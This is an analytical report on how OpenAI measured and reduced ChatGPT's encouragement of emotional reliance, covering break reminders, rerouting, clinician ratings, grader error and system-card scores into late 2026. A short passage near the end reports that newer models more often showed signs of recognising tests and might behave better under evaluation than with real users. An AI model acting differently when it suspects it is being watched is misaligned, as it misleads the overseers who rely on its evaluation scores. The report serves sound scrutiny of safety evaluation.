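The break reminder tells users that they have been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. In the version OpenAI showed at launch, the two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminder depends on session length, which is a poor guide to over-reliance. The translator who uses a chatbot for work eight hours a day would probably see it often, while the student who opens the app for five minutes between lectures but panics during an outage might never see it.

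In the same post, OpenAI wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. A user who returns often out of dependence would look like a success by that measure, as in the A/B tests.

Rerouting uses a system that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In early September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By the end of the month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had described the switches more broadly, as applying to "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.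 ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and would name the active model if the user asked.

Users who did not ask were not told about the switch. The Decoder reported on one user's tests, in which harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's persona also often led to a switch.

On 3 October, OpenAI began sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to the retrained GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen a non-reasoning model. It judged that GPT-5 Instant handled these messages as well as its reasoning model did. Some people who had gone back to GPT-4o could now get replies from the retrained model, but only to messages that OpenAI's system flagged. GPT-4o would still write the rest, and a contented user who spends every evening with it may show no distress and so never be rerouted.

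The combination also makes the results harder to interpret, because a drop in undesired replies in production traffic could come from better training, more rerouting or both. The offline evaluation avoids this problem because OpenAI ran it directly on the August and October versions of the model.

### Measuring again

OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for future models, and did so with GPT-5.1, so each new model gets a reliance score before its release. The company warned, however, that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, because it would keep revising its taxonomies and methods. If it adds new kinds of undesired reply to the taxonomy, an unchanged model can get a worse score. Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had not committed to a regular schedule, and called for consistent criteria and measurements over time.

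Later work on sensitive conversations concentrated on more immediate dangers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training with clinicians from the network on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. OpenAI restricts these notes to serious safety concerns and does not list emotional reliance among the areas covered. A similar tool could be useful for reliance, which often shows only across many conversations. However, it would mean keeping notes on how attached people seem, and many users might find that intrusive.

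OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced another product measure in February, a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Like the break reminders, it does not depend on retraining the model.

### What OpenAI did not publish

Outside researchers can read the five steps, the sentence about exclusive attachment, the Model Spec and the sample reply. They can't repeat the work, because OpenAI did not release the following:

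- **The full taxonomy.** Without it, nobody outside can check where OpenAI draws the line in cases like the man who knows nobody in his new town. Other researchers have published this kind of material. Sharma and colleagues, for example, print their scheme for classifying attachment, with a definition and the characteristics of each level.
- **The training data.** OpenAI has not disclosed how many example conversations it used, where they came from, in which languages they were, or how many of the replies clinicians wrote.
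- **The reward design.** It is unknown whether the model earned points for encouraging contact with other people, lost points for claiming affection, or both, and how much these points counted against users' approval. In the earlier example with two replies, that weight alone decided which one the training favoured.
- **The test conversations and the grader's instructions.** Keeping them private has a benefit, since a developer could otherwise train a model on the test. But it also means that only OpenAI can run it.
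- **The way it settled disagreements between clinicians.** OpenAI acknowledged that they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the replies. It said that measuring this helped it align the model with "sound clinical judgment", but not whose judgment it followed.

The disagreements among OpenAI's experts may not be random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health, using the same instructions and eight criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Each had a coherent but different clinical philosophy, which led them to rate the same reply differently. OpenAI used a different measure and many more clinicians, so the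 figures are not comparable, but its experts may have differed for similar reasons.

Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely user, "I'm here anytime." One clinician gives the reply 5 out of 5 because the user needs to feel welcome. Another gives it 1 because it encourages the user to come back instead of calling someone. Both find a stiff reply mediocre and give it a 3. Each reply averages 3, so a reward based on averages would treat them as equally good. OpenAI could instead have followed the majority, asked the clinicians to discuss each case until they agreed, or removed disputed replies from the training data. Removing them would leave the model with the least guidance on the conversations that experts find hardest.

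## What the reported 80% reduction measures

OpenAI's headline in October 2025 was that the retrained model gave replies that fell short of its desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often. The 80% is the figure for emotional reliance in production traffic. On the same day OpenAI published two other results for emotional reliance:

| Method | Model used for comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
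| Estimate from production traffic | GPT-5, version of 15 August | Size not published | About 80% fewer undesired responses |
| Ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists | GPT-4o | 507 replies in challenging conversations | 42% fewer undesired responses |
| Automated grader in an offline evaluation | GPT-5, version of 15 August | More than 1,000 challenging conversations | Compliant replies up from 50% to 97% |

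OpenAI gives the last result more exactly in its system card addendum, as a rise in the not_unsafe score from 0.507 to 0.976. The share of failing replies therefore fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%.

The same retraining reduced bad replies by 95%, 80% or 42%, depending on how OpenAI measured them. The average of these figures, 72%, doesn't describe any actual set of conversations.

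### Different conversations and different baselines

The production estimate covers whatever users wrote, in conversations where the retrained model is mostly following its own earlier replies. The offline evaluation uses hard conversations that typically already contain a past model's bad replies. The retrained model may have to change course after twenty messages of pet names and promises without seeming to reject the user. These are different tasks, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

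The clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. This should have made their figure larger, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. For example, if GPT-4o gave 100 undesired replies in some set of conversations and the August GPT-5 gave 80, a further 80% reduction would leave 16, which is 84% fewer than GPT-4o. The 42% reduction the clinicians found would leave 58.

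The different baselines therefore don't explain why the clinicians found a smaller improvement, unless the 15 August version was worse than GPT-4o. The clinicians may have rated harder conversations or applied stricter standards, or their ratings may have been noisy.

The clinicians' sample was also fairly small, at 507 replies. OpenAI published neither a confidence interval nor the rates needed to calculate one. If half of the replies came from each model, and clinicians disliked 50% of GPT-4o's and 29% of the new model's, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 27% to 54%. If they disliked only 20% of GPT-4o's replies and the proportional reduction were the same, it would run from about 12% to 62%. In either case, the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

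The offline evaluation has a larger sample, but it focuses on cases that earlier models handled badly, which puts those models at a disadvantage. For example, if two equally good models each fail on 10 of 100 conversations, with only two failures in common, the first scores 0% on a test made of its own ten failures, and the second scores 80%.

OpenAI drew on the weaknesses of more than one model, so the effect on its own test is probably milder. The production estimate, which does not depend on a hand-picked set of hard cases, also shows a large improvement. But the test can still exaggerate the difference between the August and October models, and its scores depend on its details. When OpenAI scored the same two models again in November, the August model got 0.688 instead of 0.507.

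### What the percentages leave out

An 80% reduction is a relative figure, so readers can't tell from it what the failure rate was before or after. A fall from 10% to 2% is an 80% reduction, and so is a fall from 0.1% to 0.02%, but the first is a fall of 8 percentage points and the second a fall of 0.08.

At the higher rates, someone who sends a chatbot thirty emotional messages every evening would go from three undesired replies an evening to about four a week. At the lower rates, she would go from roughly one a month to one every five or six months.

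OpenAI did not publish the remaining failure rate for the production estimate or the clinicians' ratings, so only the offline result can be given as both a relative fall (95%) and an absolute one (about 47 percentage points). OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard cases in the offline test do not represent average traffic, so that test's initial failure rate of 49.3% can't be used as the starting point for the other two results.

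The denominator of the 80% is also unclear. OpenAI says its production estimate for psychosis and mania covers challenging conversations, but for emotional reliance it refers only to the rate of non-compliant responses in recent production traffic. If that means the rate among all responses, it would also fall if fewer emotionally reliant users wrote to the model, for instance because they had gone back to GPT-4o.

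The 80% figure also doesn't separate serious failures from trivial ones. A reply in which the chatbot claims to have missed the user could count the same as one in which it tells her to drop her friends. If 85 of every 100 undesired replies were minor and 15 serious, OpenAI could reach an 80% reduction by removing 80 of the minor ones and none of the serious ones. There is no evidence that this happened, but a breakdown by type of failure would show whether it did.

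*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable*, published in *BMJ Mental Health*, calls for such breakdowns.

The article (2026) finds that postpartum depression makes up 26.8% of the mental health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's open test of health conversations, while suicidal crisis makes up only 4.5%. An overall score on such a test mostly reflects the common topics. OpenAI's emotional reliance test may be just as uneven, and the 2.4% of replies that still fail could all be to one kind of user.

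### Finding rare messages

OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages indicated potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Signs this rare are hard to count, as the earlier detector example showed.

If 300 of a million messages show the signs, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 270. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,700, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in five of its roughly 1,270 flags is right.

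Someone who simply counted the flags would conclude that 0.127% of messages showed signs of attachment, more than four times the true share. The count can be corrected if the detector's error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the estimated true share is (0.127% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.001), or 0.03%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the same count would give 0.019%, so an error of one message in 10,000 would change the estimate by more than a third.

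OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It did not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected the 0.03% figure for false positives.

The detector's mistakes can also distort the 80% reduction, in either direction. Suppose the share of undesired replies to the 270 messages it catches falls from 20% to 4%, an 80% reduction. The 30 messages it misses may well be the subtle ones, such as a casual remark about cancelling dinner with friends again. If half of the replies to those are undesired both before and after retraining, the number of undesired replies to all 300 messages falls from 69 to about 26, a reduction of only 63%.

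False alarms can have the opposite effect. If both models give undesired replies to 1% of the 1,000 wrongly flagged messages, those ten failures lower the measured improvement from 80% to about 67%. OpenAI's estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

### How far the clinicians agreed

OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time across all three of its areas. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half of the time.

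A common way to correct for chance is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce and divide by the most that was left to gain:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 if the clinicians agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Chance agreement depends on what share of replies each clinician approves, which OpenAI did not publish. If both approve half, they would agree by chance on 50% of replies. If both approve 80%, they would agree by chance on 68%, because they would both approve most of the replies.

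| Replies each clinician finds desirable | Agreement by chance | 71% becomes | 77% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

OpenAI called the reliability "fair". On the scale used in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, "fair" means 0.40 to 0.59 and anything lower is "poor". The first row fits OpenAI's description, but OpenAI did not say which scale or reliability measure it used.

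Disagreement among clinicians might also explain part of the gap between 42% and 80%. Suppose every reply is either good or bad, and each clinician misjudges 15% of them at random. Two such clinicians would agree 74.5% of the time, which is in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 8%, an 80% reduction, each clinician would on average report a fall from 43% to about 21%, a reduction of only 52%. The reported reduction would be smaller than the real one because clinicians would mistakenly mark some of the better model's good replies as bad.

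This example probably gives OpenAI too much credit, because some of the disagreement between clinicians is systematic. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of a chatbot. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, while another gave the same replies a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. The stricter psychiatrist might rate an old and a new model almost equally badly.

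Clinicians can agree more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. They had practised together beforehand and used a form with 30 specific items for rating the chatbot. They also all worked for the same company and received feedback between batches, which may have brought their views closer together. The study concerns suicide risk, where raters can check whether the chatbot asked a direct question or gave a crisis line, and there are fewer such checks for emotional reliance.

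### One taxonomy for training and grading

OpenAI trains and grades the model using the same taxonomy, so a mistake in the taxonomy can affect the model and its score in the same way. Some overlap between training and grading is unavoidable because a developer has to test for the behaviour it wants.

The closing question in OpenAI's sample reply may be an example. If Casey Newton is right that such a question encourages dependence, but the taxonomy treats it as good practice, then training makes the question more common and the grader passes it. The model could score 0.976 while asking it in every conversation.

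A model can also learn the outward signs of a good reply. For example, a user whose only close friend has just died might write that ChatGPT is all she has left. A reply telling her that real people can surprise her and that she deserves connection with others would contain what a grader might look for, but it would be badly timed, and she might well stop reading.

The scores in the OpenAI addendum are compatible with this worry but don't confirm it. Scores rose by 0.469 for emotional reliance and 0.653 for mental health, the two categories with new tests. Among the other eleven categories of disallowed content, the largest gain was 0.125, and one score fell slightly. This pattern is to be expected whether targeted training worked or the model learned to satisfy two particular sets of grading rules.

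Telling these apart requires knowing how often the grader is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how an imperfect grader distorts a pass rate. In one of its examples, a grader wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, so a model that is right half the time would score 60%. The score can be corrected in the same way as for the detector of rare messages, by having people label a sample of answers and using those labels to measure both error rates.

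This kind of correction can go wrong if the grader makes different mistakes with different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well automated graders could tell right from wrong answers to biology questions, on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of the two subjects studied, applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse.

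OpenAI's grader might have a similar difficulty if the retrained October model's bad replies resemble good ones more closely than the August model's did. If the grader never marks a good reply as bad and caught 90% of the August model's bad replies, that model's true failure rate was about 55%. Under those assumptions, if the grader catches only half of the October model's bad replies, that model's true failure rate is 4.8% instead of 2.4%, and the reduction is 91%. If it catches only a fifth, the true rate is 12% and the reduction is 78%. The October model would therefore still follow the policy much more often even if the grader were mediocre, but the exact figure of 95% is not very reliable.

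Such a calculation checks only whether the grader applies the policy correctly. People who did not write the policy should judge whether it is right. The clinicians' ratings come closest to an independent check, and they show the smallest improvement. They are not fully independent, because clinicians from the same network helped shape the training, and OpenAI has not said whether the raters knew which model wrote each reply. Bentley and colleagues hid the chatbots' names from their raters. They also reported a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 between their automated grader and their clinicians' consensus. OpenAI published no such figure for its emotional reliance grader.

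The software developer Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain. OpenAI has since disclosed more about a different test, MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 synthetic conversations and criteria written by specialists. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results.

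### How many people the 0.15% represents

OpenAI also estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) gave the same figure on 5 November. At 800 million users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

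The share of users is higher than the share of messages partly because one flagged message is enough to count a person. Heavy users are therefore also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% per message, someone who sends 100 ordinary messages a week would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag. At that rate, OpenAI's estimate would have been far higher than 0.15% of users, so its system must either be more accurate or recheck its flags.

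News reports described the 1.2 million people in stronger terms than OpenAI did. WIRED wrote that they "may be prioritizing talking to ChatGPT over their loved ones, school, or work", and Platformer referred to a potentially unhealthy bond. OpenAI estimated only how many people show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". That number could include the widower who wishes his chatbot good morning and still goes to his card game, although he is not over-reliant.

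The true number of over-reliant users could be lower for this reason, or higher if many of them never write anything that a detector recognises. A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year, because the same 1.2 million might appear every week or the group might largely change. Some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, so adding these people to the 0.15% whose conversations indicated possible suicidal planning or intent could count some people twice. WIRED updated its article the next day to give the two figures separately instead of combining them.

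The 80% reduction describes the model's replies, so it also doesn't mean that 960,000 of the 1.2 million people were no longer attached to ChatGPT. The 0.15% figure describes signs in what users write, and OpenAI gave only one such estimate, so it can't show a change. The company published no data on what happened in these people's lives. Newton, in Platformer, hoped that OpenAI would release new figures within six months or a year showing whether the harms themselves had become less common.

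## Scores and tests of later ChatGPT models, November 2025 to late 2026

After October 2025, OpenAI published emotional reliance scores in the system cards for its new models. The scores come from two tests, both of which OpenAI revised during this period. In the fixed test, a model writes the next reply in a prepared conversation. In the dynamic test, the model talks to a simulated user, and the score is the share of all its replies that comply with policy.

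The table covers the fast models that handle most everyday ChatGPT messages. Each column holds the results from one system card. Scores can be compared within a column but generally not across columns, even for the same model.

| Model | Fixed, Oct 2025 | Fixed, Nov 2025 | Fixed, Dec 2025 | Dynamic, Mar 2026 | Dynamic, May 2026 | Dynamic, Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 | | | | |
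| GPT-5, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.976 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | | | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.992 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | | | | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | | | | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | | | | | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | | | | | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | | | | | | 0.961 |
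| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | | | | | | 0.965 |

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the fixed test

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 as a more conversational successor to GPT-5. It scored 0.945 for emotional reliance, down from 0.986 for the October version of GPT-5. The share of failing replies nearly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

In live A/B tests, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October version, though with low statistical confidence. In both kinds of test, GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI launched the model and said it was investigating.

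OpenAI did not name a cause for the drop. The more conversational manner may have caused it, since a chatty model has more chances to sound like a friend. GPT-5.3 Instant doesn't fit this explanation well, because OpenAI tuned it to interrupt conversations less, with fewer caveats and dead ends, and it scored higher than both of its predecessors.

OpenAI wrote in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" on emotional reliance, among other areas. That was true of the slower reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.938, slightly less than GPT-5.1 Instant. Both GPT-5.1 models got exactly the same emotional reliance scores as in November, so the test had probably not changed, and GPT-5.2 Instant was probably still well below the October version of GPT-5.

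### Conversations with a simulated user

In March 2026 OpenAI switched to dynamic evaluations for emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that some of OpenAI's older tests were saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly show further progress. The October version of GPT-5 had failed in only 1.4% of the fixed conversations.

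OpenAI describes its simulated users as realistic but adversarial, meaning they try to draw out replies the model should not give. It has not published the simulated users' instructions or the length of the conversations.

Suppose a simulated user plays the student who has stopped answering her flatmates. The model suggests talking to one of them. She replies that the model is trying to get rid of her, like everyone else, and asks whether it cares about her at all. A fixed test might end after the model's first suggestion, and the model would pass. The dynamic test continues. On the fifth request, the model might give in and tell her that it will always be there for her. She can then quote that promise back whenever the model mentions her flatmates.

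GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992, so about 1 message in 125 broke the policy. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.952 and GPT-5.1 Instant 0.945. GPT-5.1 Instant also scored 0.945 on the fixed test, presumably by coincidence, because the two tests count different things.

The dynamic test is closer to real use because the model continues from its own earlier replies rather than those of an older model. This also makes models harder to compare, since they no longer face the same conversation. A model that sets a friendly limit at the start may get an easier conversation, while one that flirts in its second message may spend the next twenty trying to end the flirtation.

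Simulated users also differ from lonely people. A real user may close the app after a disappointing reply and come back the next evening, or move to another chatbot. OpenAI describes long conversations, but not repeat visits by the same user.

### From messages to conversations

A score per message can look better than the experience of a user who sends many. If a model scores 0.961 and each of its replies has the same independent chance of breaking the policy, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation comply is 0.961 multiplied by itself 20 times:

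0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.45

About 45% of the conversations would be free of violations. At a score of 0.989, about 80% would be. A difference of less than three percentage points per message thus leads to a difference of about 35 points per conversation.

Replies in a conversation are not independent. A chatbot that has told a user it loves her may well say so again, and one that has declined twice will probably decline a third time. The distribution of violations therefore matters a lot, but OpenAI's scores don't show it.

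In 100 conversations of 20 replies each, a model that scores 0.961 breaks the policy in 78 of its 2,000 messages. Those violations could be spread across 78 conversations, with one in each, or concentrated in as few as four.

A user would probably prefer the first model, which slips once in most conversations but recovers, to the second, which is reliable with almost everyone but fails badly with a few. One claim of affection among nineteen sensible replies may do little harm, while twenty in a row could encourage exclusive attachment. Readers could tell the two models apart if OpenAI published both the share of conversations with at least one violation and the share with many.

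None of these percentages describes ordinary use of ChatGPT. Besides choosing hard cases, OpenAI tests the model alone, without safeguards such as rerouting.

### Old models with new scores

A model's score can change a lot when the test changes. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 in the system card of 27 October 2025 and 0.688 in the system card of 12 November. OpenAI had warned that the new test might evolve. The October version's score rose much less, from 0.976 to 0.986, because it had little room to rise.

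The relative improvement between the two versions stayed at about 95%, but the absolute difference shrank from 47 percentage points to 30, so any description of the improvement's size needs to include the test date.

GPT-5.2 Instant's score on the dynamic test also changed, from 0.952 in March 2026 to 0.992 in May. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant seemed clearly better, with 0.8% of its messages breaking the policy compared with 4.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant. By May the difference had almost disappeared, with rates of 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

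Comparing scores from different cards can make a decline look like an improvement. In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 0.963 is a decline from 0.992, but it is higher than GPT-5.2 Instant's March score of 0.952.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives another reason not to compare scores from different cards. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of its older ones, which may have changed since launch. When an older model's score rises, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the model improved, the simulated users became less demanding or the grader became more lenient.

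### GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports a score of 0.963, down from 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant. The share of messages that broke the policy rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, but OpenAI did not find the change statistically significant.

If every message were an independent trial, a few hundred messages from each model would normally be enough to make such a difference significant, and fifteen conversations of 20 replies already contain 300. Since the difference was not significant, either the test is small or the violations are concentrated in a few conversations. If they are concentrated, the number of conversations matters more than the number of messages, because one bad conversation can add ten or more violations.

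For the fixed tests in the same card, OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test. This method counts only the conversations in which one model passed and the other failed, and is used to check whether chance could easily explain the split between them. OpenAI did not specify its method for the dynamic tests, where the two models' conversations diverge after the first reply.

OpenAI also checked live experiments with GPT-5.5 Instant and observed no increase in undesirable responses for emotional reliance. This result is reassuring but weak evidence, because such responses are rare. Suppose a live test covers a million user messages to each model, and 300 of each million show signs of heightened attachment. If the old model gives an undesirable response to 2% of those 300 and the new one to 4%, OpenAI would see 6 from the old model and 12 from the new one, a real doubling that would be hard to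 distinguish from chance.

Some evidence suggests that the decline was real. OpenAI retested the original GPT-5.5 Instant for its August card, and the model scored 0.965, almost the same as in May. GPT-5.3 Instant again scored higher, at 0.987. The two runs may not be fully independent, because they may have used many of the same starting cases, but a chance difference would be less likely to appear twice.

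OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and the updated versions scored 0.988 and 0.989. On 6 August, it replaced the model in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.961 and 0.965. The share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1% for the June update to 3.9% for Sol.

OpenAI called Sol largely comparable to the June update. On the dynamic tests, the only decline it described as statistically significant was in self-harm, where the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901. In live experiments, it again saw no increase in undesirable responses in any of the three areas, and it promised to investigate why those results differed from its prepared tests.

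In both May and August, a new generation scored about three percentage points lower than the version it replaced. This may be because each new model needs its own corrections before it matches its predecessor on emotional reliance. The GPT-5.5 updates fit this explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and two statistically insignificant declines are weak evidence of a pattern.

### Reasoning models

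OpenAI tests its reasoning models separately. Their scores have varied more than those of the fast models:

| Model | Fixed, Nov 2025 | Fixed, Dec 2025 | Dynamic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 | | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | | | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | | | 0.953 |
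| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July version | | | 0.957 |

Models that reasoned more did not reliably reply better to attached users. In November 2025, GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.812, far below the retrained fast model's 0.986. For emotional reliance, at least, this supports OpenAI's decision the month before to have the fast model, rather than a reasoning model, answer messages that showed acute distress. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, had the best score of its generation.

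GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the fixed test of emotional reliance, but OpenAI found with high statistical confidence that it did better in the live A/B test. OpenAI attached high confidence to none of the other changes in emotional reliance discussed here for GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6.

Both results could be correct. A model might rarely start giving bad replies to ordinary users, but be poor at changing course when a conversation is already full of an older model's bad replies. If so, the live result would be more relevant to most people, and the fixed result more relevant to users who bring a long history of declarations of love from an older model.

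For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also used a method it calls deployment simulation. It took past conversations between GPT-5.5 and users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed the final reply and had the new model write another. An automated system then labelled the new replies. This lets OpenAI estimate, before a model is released, how often the model will break OpenAI's policies in ordinary traffic. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

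The two changes OpenAI considered significant were in other areas. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The method complements the dynamic test because it uses real people's messages, but it can't show how they would have reacted to the new reply.

### GPT-6

OpenAI continued to report the dynamic test for adults with GPT-6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Later that month OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which did not differ significantly from their GPT-5.6 counterparts on these tests. It also renamed the score from "not_unsafe" to "safe", but the score still measures the share of messages that comply with policy.

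OpenAI describes broader training for Astra than the targeted retraining of October 2025. OpenAI taught the model the Model Spec through many varied examples of how the principles apply in real situations, and also how to respond to signs of mental health problems. It wanted the model's judgment to carry over to new situations. This could help with emotional reliance, where a user's message rarely matches a prepared example, but OpenAI has not separated the effect of this training from that of other changes.

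Scores may become less informative as models get better at recognising tests. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, OpenAI found signs that Astra suspected a test in 8.83% of its runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. These findings are not about emotional conversations, but a model that recognises a simulated lonely user might reply more carefully than it would to a real one.

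New products can also create situations that the existing test doesn't cover. In late September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra that follow up with users by text message, email and Slack as well as in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran additional tests on them for problems such as malicious emails, deception and actions beyond the user's instructions, but reported none for emotional reliance. Dots are meant for tasks rather than company, but a user who has decided to spend less time with a chatbot may find that harder if it can message them first.

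OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026 and, unlike the reliance test, it is open to outsiders. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Diario TI reports that just over half of the conversations are not acute, so the test also covers everyday requests for support. The criteria cover things such as empathy, respect for autonomy and seeking context. These are relevant to reliance, but a high total score would not show that a model discourages exclusive attachment.

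### Users under 18

OpenAI first published separate scores for users under 18 in August 2026. It applies stricter rules to them in several areas, including emotional reliance. ChatGPT may role-play a romance with an adult, within limits, but should refuse to do so with a teenager. It should also not present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and if a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. OpenAI trained the model on additional safety data for this purpose.

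On emotional reliance among teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.927. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.927, its May update 0.944 and its June update 0.937. These scores are lower than the adult scores in the same card, but the teenage test is different and its rules are stricter, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT treats teenagers worse.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models in any of the six areas it tested for teenagers, including eating disorders, where the score rose from 0.635 for the June update to 0.808 for Sol. A rise that large would normally be significant in a test of a hundred or more conversations, so at least some of the tests probably used fewer. The fall of 0.016 in the emotional reliance score is therefore no reason for alarm, but the test might also miss a larger fall.

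OpenAI added new protections for teenagers to GPT-6 Astra's post-training. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas, including emotional reliance, though the largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also scored higher on emotional reliance than their predecessors.

OpenAI ran Astra's test with the protections for teenagers switched on, so the result applies only to users correctly identified as under 18. In December 2025, OpenAI was beginning to introduce a system that predicts users' ages. In October 2026, the American non-profit Common Sense Media published its own assessment of ChatGPT for teenagers. BusinessToday's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that accounts registered to adults did not switch to the version for minors during repeated tests, even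 when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The testers also found ChatGPT could still behave like a friend and express feelings, preferences and moods. BusinessToday does not report how often this happened. The institute behind the assessment receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and companies whose products it evaluates, but says it works independently.

This finding may be consistent with OpenAI's scores. A chatbot can tell a 14-year-old that it is in a good mood and has missed their chats without starting a romance or claiming to replace the teenager's friends. OpenAI has not published the policy that determines whether such a reply passes.

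## How Anthropic and other developers handle reliance, 2025 to 2026

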